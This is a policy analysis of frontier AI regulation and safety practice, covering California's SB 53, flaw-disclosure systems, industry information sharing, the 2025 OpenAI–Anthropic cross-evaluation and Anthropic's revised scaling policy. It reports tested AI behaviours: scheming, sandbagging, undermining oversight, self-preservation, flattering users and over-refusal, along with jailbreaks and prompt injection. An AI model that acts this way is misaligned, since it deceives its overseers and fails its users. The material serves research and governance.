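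Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first offence could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and that bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the law sets no fine if they fail to do so.

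California's law gives whistleblowers more protection than Anthropic suggested. A developer may not punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. These protections apply only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

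The law mainly helps rivals by making a developer's published policy more believable, because lying about it now carries a penalty. But the policy is still a poor basis for a joint commitment, because a large developer can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic wrote in late 2025 that the law ensures developers cannot quietly abandon such practices later. This is true of publication, but a developer can still openly drop a particular safeguard.

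### Does the threshold favour large companies?

The final text of SB 53 gives little support to McCune's argument that it would put start-ups at a disadvantage. A start-up that trains a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the law. One that trains a larger model but earns less than $500 million need only publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. These duties cost little compared with training such a model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the heavier duties fall on five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

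The opposite complaint, that the law's computing threshold misses dangerous models, is more persuasive. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models did not, although US government testing had found them far more vulnerable to jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could increasingly fall below the threshold. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

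The legislature partly accepted this. It acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and it required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year from 2027 whether to change the definitions. Only the legislature can act on the recommendations.

### Could publication help attackers?

A policy that explained exactly how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them. SB 53 therefore allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the type of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The legislature gave a similar reason for keeping incident reports confidential, saying that publishing them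 could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

The policies published so far suggest that these protections are sufficient. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* discloses that the company protects its weights with encryption, monitoring, multi-factor authentication and approval by more than one person. Attackers and competitors would already expect these measures, and a competitor would learn very little about how to improve its own security.

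The greater risk is probably that companies redact too much. The developer makes the first judgement about what is sensitive, and outsiders cannot see what it removed. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, but SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union gives the regulator more information than California does, and the public less. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and lets the regulator consider other measures such as the number of users. Developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter requires them to give their safety policy to the EU's AI Office. As Zhu explains, signatories must assess the policy at least every twelve months. They must send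 each update to the office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the policy changed. California allows 30 days to publish a material change, and requires developers to explain why they made it but not to describe how the text differs. California makes the policy itself public, subject to redactions, whereas OpenAI's public document is, for EU purposes, only a summary of the policy it maintains under the Code. The EU's list of risks is also broader. OpenAI's document covers harmful manipulation, including interference in elections, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include.

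### The first policies under the law, and a complaint against OpenAI

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. Separating the two is reasonable because a company might otherwise hesitate to promise more than the law requires. But as a result, a developer's legal duty to follow its own policy probably applies only to the compliance framework, and Anthropic decides which promises go into it.

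California has no routine way to check whether companies comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The Midas Project, the nonprofit that had criticised companies' performance on the Seoul commitments, made an early accusation of non-compliance in February 2026.

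The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a newly released coding model and the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without them and so broke its own policy, which is illegal under SB 53.

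OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the policy as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card published with the model. Indirect tests and its internal experts' judgement indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

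Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

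The Midas Project has a strong case about the timing. A rule does little to constrain a company that can publish its interpretation of the rule together with the product the rule might have held back. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. Before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues had pointed out that nobody knew exactly what would count as a developer violating its own policy. The law allows good faith as a defence against a charge of making a misleading statement, but not against a charge of failing to follow the policy.

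Publication made the dispute possible because outsiders could compare the policy with the system card. But it could not settle how autonomous the model was, because The Midas Project had no demonstration like those that accompany vulnerability reports, and OpenAI was relying on its own indirect tests.

In May 2026 OpenAI separated its documents much as Anthropic had. Its new Frontier Governance Framework is its official policy under SB 53, while OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document divides each of three main risks into three tiers of increasing danger. For example, a model reaches the third tier for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Most of the tiers for loss of control are "exploratory", and OpenAI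 may change them substantially.

In the section on safeguards, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" but does not tie a particular safeguard to any tier. The Midas Project's complaint depended on such a link, so a similar complaint would be harder to bring under the new document. This is some evidence for the worry about vague promises, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for writing a general document, such as having to satisfy two legal systems. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to what OpenAI tells the public about its Preparedness Framework.

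### What independent reviews found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic's safety policy received a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. The panel based these grades on everything it read about a company's approach, not just its compliance documents, and the institute could not independently verify what companies said about themselves.

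The panel found that the five companies had published fuller policies as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws had some effect on the policies' content. But the policies still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. At OpenAI, leaders could override the internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could halt a release without top executives' agreement.

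One reviewer criticized xAI after finding no procedure that connects a breach of its thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. SB 53 requires a policy to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding on a release. xAI is probably a large developer under the law, and if so, the gap may be a violation as well as a weakness.

Zhu found no effect of SB 53 on companies' openness about revisions. Readers could not identify 60% of material changes from the company's own account in three revisions completed before the law took effect, and 67% in five completed afterwards. This is a weak test of the law because the sample is tiny and one of the later revisions was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic treats as voluntary. Anthropic's compliance document, which the law does cover, is a more telling example. By July 2026 it had a changelog describing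 four versions, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its website, so nobody could check the changelog against them.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text, like those Anthropic already publishes, would be enough. This would take very little work, and rivals could see at once whether a developer had relaxed a safeguard.

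### OpenAI changes its position

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI wanted more regulation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published a proposal in June to write recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law. In August, a month after its models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of new models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

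This revived the argument about incumbents. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who heads an AI control systems company. He argued that the extra costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer competitors, but allowed that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI reported that tighter security had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

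Whether the new duties would form a moat depends mostly on the revenue threshold. If they applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, they would fall on OpenAI and its largest rivals, which can afford them. Kimura's concern would become more serious if California lowered the threshold, which it might have to do to cover smaller developers with dangerous models.

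## 2025 to early 2026: reporting model flaws and sharing them between developers

California's law does not set up a channel for people who find a flaw in one company's model to warn its rivals, whose models may well have the same flaw. For ordinary software, CERT/CC and similar coordinators relay such warnings. In 2025 and early 2026, researchers tried to build an equivalent for AI, while the largest American developers began using their own private channel.

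### Why the software procedure fits badly

Disclosure of a software flaw normally ends with a patch. A model flaw, such as a way to make a model give harmful help, often has no clean patch because the behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than a line of code an engineer can correct. A developer can train the model further or add a filter to check its answers, but either may only make the failure rarer. An old flaw can also return in the next model, because that model comes from a new training run.

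It can even be hard to tell whether a model has a particular flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that models behave probabilistically and have no sharp line between an exploited and an unexploited state. A model might refuse a dangerous request nineteen times and answer it on the twentieth, so someone has to decide what failure rate counts as a flaw. Repairs are also hard to confirm, because most people access these models over the internet and cannot see which version they are using. If an attack stops working after a month, the researcher who found it may not know whether the company fixed the flaw or replaced the model.

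A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, whereas users of ordinary software have to install the patch. A developer that has released its model's weights loses this advantage because it cannot recall the copies.

Some attacks work on many companies' models, and each company has to make its own repair, as with the thousands of Android apps whose developers had all made the same mistake. But the AI companies also lack a common reference number for these flaws. Some flaws in machine-learning software have CVE identifiers, but the CVE system has few precedents for flaws in the models themselves, so two companies may struggle to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw.

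*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes the view that AI doesn't need a separate procedure, which looks only at outcomes. On this view, if a command makes a product leak private data, the product has a vulnerability, whether the weak point was a database or a language model. That seems right for leaks, but it is less helpful when a model explains how to make a weapon, because nobody has broken into anything and customers' data is safe.

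Piao and colleagues describe an early case in which a research team reported a single weakness to the makers of several commercial language models. The team received little response, and most of the makers did not fix it at the time.

### The proposal for a coordination centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and many co-authors, proposed that researchers report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules when looking for them. Companies would accept a broad range of reports and give good-faith researchers legal protection, like the safe harbor that CISA recommends to software vendors. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw affected.

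*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar centre, which could route reports by letting recipients subscribe to tags. For example, Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to reports tagged as a danger to cybersecurity. The centre would then not need to work out who should hear about each flaw, which is one of the slowest parts of handling a large software vulnerability case.

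Legal protection matters because this research mostly involves trying to defeat safeguards, which companies' terms of use tend to forbid. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, urged policymakers and developers to adopt safe harbors that cover both good-faith safety research and auditing. But a company can waive only its own legal claims. If a flaw makes an image model produce sexual images of children, a researcher who keeps the evidence may be committing a crime even if the company has granted a safe harbor.

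### Which flaws companies want to hear about

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 had policies that mentioned flaws specific to AI.

Whether those policies covered a flaw depended heavily on its type. Ninety percent covered flaws that let an outsider extract a model, and 71% covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Only 27% covered jailbreaks.

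One explanation is that companies mainly want to hear about flaws that hurt themselves or their customers. A company bears the loss if its model is stolen, but a jailbreak may harm someone with no connection to the company. A more sympathetic explanation is that if a company cannot fully repair jailbreaks, it could keep paying for reports of new ones indefinitely without making the model much safer. Both explanations are probably part of the reason.

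Frontier developers do better than average at inviting reports of flaws. The 46 companies that specified which AI reports they would accept were typically model providers. Anthropic expanded its model safety bounty program in August 2024. Google runs a bounty program for AI vulnerabilities, although it accepts only three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and directs complaints about harmful content elsewhere. These programs let people report flaws to the company responsible, but do not by themselves connect that company with its competitors.

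### One report for many recipients

Longpre and a new group of co-authors compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, drawn from developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed, and those who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company.

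Eight of the twelve systems provided for some coordination with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models could have the same flaw. They concluded that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind flaw reporting for software.

Their answer, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that sends one report to many recipients. They designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. It has six compulsory fields and adds others only where they are relevant. It begins with these questions:

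- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form gives guidance on which authorities to contact and does not accept the report. Otherwise, the reporter can choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the system sends the same machine-readable text to each one chosen.

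This removes a tedious obstacle but does only part of a coordinator's job. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports, which protects them from theft but also prevents it from following a case or holding several companies to a common publication date. A body such as CERT/CC would still have to do that. Longpre and colleagues had tested prototypes with security researchers by June 2026 but had not yet measured whether the system led to more reports or faster repairs.

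President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. ISACs usually let companies in one sector, such as banking, exchange warnings about attacks, and this would be the first for a particular technology. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that a draft memo was still passing between agencies and that the centre had no timeline. The White House did launch a clearinghouse in July, but it coordinates repairs to vulnerable software, not to AI models, according to Gold (2026) in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

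Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said the government wanted to design the AI centre well enough that companies would not later feel they needed a separate group. The largest developers had already been part of a separate arrangement for almost a year when he said this.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. On March 28, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information about frontier AI. It covers three categories:

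- **Flaws**, such as jailbreaks and the poisoning of training data
- **Threats**, such as likely attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

The last category is the most relevant to coordination. If one developer finds that its new model can do something dangerous, its rivals' models may soon be able to do the same, and an early warning would give them time to prepare tests and safeguards.

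The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a company could use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to build tests or to generate training data that teaches its own model to resist them, but it could not use them simply to make a better product. This limit is probably hard to enforce for information about capabilities of concern, since a company cannot forget what a rival's model can do when planning its own research.

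The members' lawyers spent about a year defining the scope and the legal protections. Competition law was one concern, because agreements between rivals can attract regulators' attention. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November 2026 that the 2015 law protecting businesses that exchange information on digital threats was due to expire the following month.

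The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have either a legitimate or a dangerous purpose. A shared set of such requests is valuable because, when companies refuse different requests, a determined user has a reason to try one company's model after another.

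The new agreement goes further than the White House commitments, which required only membership of a forum. But as the Forum describes it, the agreement enables members to share information about model flaws without requiring them to do so. The Forum also does not describe any deadline for acting on a warning, such as the one Project Zero sets for software vendors.

The Forum's membership is also narrow. xAI is not a member, and neither are DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, so they would not receive a warning shared through the Forum about a flaw common to most models. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

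In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum argued that governments should keep this kind of sharing separate from compulsory incident reporting, because companies would share less if telling a rival about a near miss created a duty to tell a regulator. The argument is plausible, and software vendors have similar worries. The drawback of separation is that rivals might hear of a theft of model weights that hurts nobody only if the developer chose to tell them, since California's law does not require developers to report one.

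### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, two Forum members, OpenAI and Anthropic, went beyond exchanging reports and ran their own internal safety tests on each other's models. Each company's tests reflect what it has learned about how models fail, so a rival can benefit from that knowledge without receiving the tests.

Both companies published their results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, and OpenAI (2025) describes the other half. The companies tested models that were already on sale, using the ordinary developer API, and agreed to relax some external filters that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models rather than products such as ChatGPT, which have additional safeguards.

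| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models under test | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, flattery of users, self-preservation, whistleblowing by the model, undermining oversight | Obeying the operator's instructions over a user's, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming |
| Good results | o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best public models, or better | Claude models were strong at keeping to the operator's instructions |
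| Poor results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests | Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and declined up to 70% of questions in tests for false statements |

Anthropic did much of its work with an automated agent, built on a version of Claude, that held long simulated conversations with each model. Another Claude model scored the conversations. Because a company's own model may be biased when judging competitors, Anthropic hid the identity of the model under test, except in rare cases where that model named itself. Bowman and colleagues warned that the absolute scores meant little because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

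Neither company found its rival's models clearly worse overall. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models (no more inclined to harmful behaviour), although o4-mini did worse in the automated conversations. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree, and in extreme cases models encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. OpenAI found o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 the least prone to scheming.

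The arrangement resembled vulnerability disclosure, and differed from safety policies, in that the tester published the findings rather than the company whose model had the problem. Anthropic showed OpenAI its results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, much as CERT/CC lets a vendor comment on a draft notice. OpenAI said the results largely confirmed its existing research priorities, and Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's tests.

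The exercise was a weak check on the release of dangerous models, though, because the models were already public and OpenAI had launched their successor, GPT-5, before the results appeared. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and could not test o3-pro because the model did not work with Anthropic's tools. The companies' tests also differed too much for a fair ranking.

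This kind of cooperation depends on access that a rival can withdraw. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month, after OpenAI allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new models.

### Sharing data on distillation attacks

In 2026 the leading American developers identified distillation attacks as a shared problem. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when a competitor collects a model's answers on a large scale without permission.

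OpenAI raised the problem in a letter to a US House committee on February 12, 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers by name. Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

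The individual questions often looked harmless, but the pattern revealed the campaigns, because hundreds of accounts were sending tens of thousands of similar requests about the same narrow skill. Anthropic also matched internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, and said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

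Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators of these attacks with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging such information through the Frontier Model Forum. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The companies present this as a safety issue, and they have a reasonable case, because a distilled model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. If its developer then releases the weights, anyone can use those abilities. But the companies also have a strong commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying their products cheaply. Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Its counts show the size of the campaigns but not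 how much the Chinese models gained from them.

This mixture of motives probably explains why rivals cooperated so readily. If OpenAI tells Anthropic which accounts are copying its model, Anthropic can block them, and OpenAI gives up nothing it wanted to keep. Both benefit because the services that resell access to Claude also resell access to other companies' models, so a network that one company detects may be attacking the other too. A list of suspicious accounts also reveals very little about how either company builds its models.

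A warning about a dangerous new capability, by contrast, would reveal to competitors how far the company's research had progressed, and they might respond by speeding up their own. The incentives for sharing a jailbreak are more mixed, since it helps a rival improve its product but also protects the public from harm that could damage the whole industry. The exchange on distillation is good evidence that the Forum can handle sensitive information when its members face the same adversary, but much weaker evidence that they would share information that put them at a disadvantage to one another.

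### What outsiders can check

The mutual tests are the easiest for outsiders to check. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their methods and published examples, and Anthropic has released some of its test materials, so other researchers can try similar tests on any of the models still available. They might not get the same results, because the companies had relaxed some filters for each other.

Anthropic's accusations about distillation are harder to check. The evidence is in account records that Anthropic holds, and publishing most of them would expose customers or teach attackers how it detects attacks. Other companies that received the indicators can compare them with their own records, but the public has to rely on what the companies say.

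The Frontier Model Forum's channel is the most opaque. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists only three publications about the channel between March 2025 and June 2026: the original announcement, the February update and the May brief. The two later documents report that sharing has improved members' safety and security, but they describe no cases and give no figures. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment in an online discussion, notes that the full agreement is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

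Much of this secrecy is justified, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential, but argue that independent auditors should see these details and publish conclusions that others can rely on. An auditor could do the same for the Forum by reading its records in confidence and reporting whether members use the channel for serious flaws.

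Even without an auditor, the Forum could also publish how many flaws its members report to one another in a year and how long the recipients take to act on them, as Project Zero does for software vendors. These figures would not help an attacker.

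## February 2026: Anthropic ties some commitments to what its rivals do

A developer risks little by telling a rival about a jailbreak, but it may lose its place at the frontier if it holds back a model until the model is safe. Anthropic's safety policy used to imply that the company would hold back an unsafe model whatever its rivals did. Version 3 of the policy, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. It made more modest promises that apply regardless of what competitors do, and others that apply only if competitors are careful too, or a long way behind. Anthropic can act on the conditional promises only if it knows what its competitors are doing, so these promises, unlike the old one, depend on disclosure.

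### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have had to stop.

The promise always had an exception. As GovAI recounts, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to any case where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the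 company was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

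The old policy had also disappointed Anthropic. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which meant it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Some safeguards that the old policy implied for later models may also be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND has described its highest level of security for model weights, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

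Another reason Karnofsky gives is that it is easier to be candid about a danger when doing so carries no automatic penalty. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a damaging pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements. This is a good argument for separating risk reports from commitments to pause, though the alternative is to have someone else assess the models. The argument applies equally to any law that attaches consequences to a company's own findings.

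### Company plans and industry recommendations

For each of four levels of dangerous ability or use, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the two lists are similar, and Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry continuously.

They are furthest apart for automated research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If some measure of computing power and efficiency normally improved ninefold each year, it would improve 81-fold at the doubled pace.

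At this level, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that access to its model or theft of the weights has not made anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including a team backed by a leading state. The argument would also have to cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, record and analyse all its critical development work, examine its models' behaviour systematically and improve its own search for jailbreaks. It could carry out this plan and still be unable to make the strong argument. As GovAI points out, protection against theft by states now appears only in the industry recommendations, although Anthropic has not lowered any of its existing safeguards.

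The Frontier Safety Roadmap turns some of these plans into public goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. By April, Anthropic had launched its security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on October 6, almost three months early, the company met another goal by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks and comparing its results with those of outside bounty hunters. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company has since set a date for publishing proposals on the pace of AI research, and promised to explain its decision if it does not publish them.

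Anthropic chooses the goals and decides whether it has met them, but outsiders can tell when a goal's date has passed, which most safety policies don't allow.

### Risk reports and outside review

Risk reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and unreleased models whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. They must cover any unreleased model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. Anthropic must also report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from how it had previously described them.

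If Anthropic judges that models like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its own model adds little to that risk, it must describe how its abilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that selects some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, can approve it.

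Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 breaks its argument about misaligned models (models with harmful goals or behaviour that nobody intended) into eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The report also includes a list of limitations and Claude's review of the assessment. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* reports that the document is 186 pages long. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk, which includes models that tamper with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low".

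Anthropic also disclosed a serious lapse. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap in the filters lasted 11 months, and that Anthropic judged its own safety less favorably than it had in February. A competitor could learn that safeguards on the public product may not cover every other route to the model. The lapse is also a reason to want outside review, since the public depended on Anthropic to find and report it.

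The policy requires such review only when the report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can publicly disagree with the report, but they cannot stop a release, and Anthropic does not have to wait for their comments before deciding.

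### Three commitments that depend on competitors

A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise that binds a developer only if its rivals do the same or, more loosely, only if they are in a specified position. An appendix to version 3.4 contains three such commitments. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have reached the automated research threshold.

1. Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
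2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.
3. Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay anything.

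The second commitment is hard to trigger because a single competitor that is careless or discloses too little can prevent it from applying. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each of five relevant competitors, it would have strong evidence about all five only 33% of the time. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to be sure which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

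None of the three requires Anthropic to wait in a close race against a careless competitor, the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that is a statement of intent. According to GovAI, Anthropic began with strong safeguards under the old policy and could lower them if others did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker requirements for future models and raises them if it has a clear lead or if others are careful.

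### Was it right to drop the promise?

GovAI's analysts were at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under an explicit promise to pause, Anthropic would have either shown that it took the danger seriously by pausing or attracted public scrutiny, and perhaps regulators' attention, by breaking the promise. If Anthropic instead acknowledges a high risk in a report and justifies releasing the model, the report is unlikely to have the same effect.

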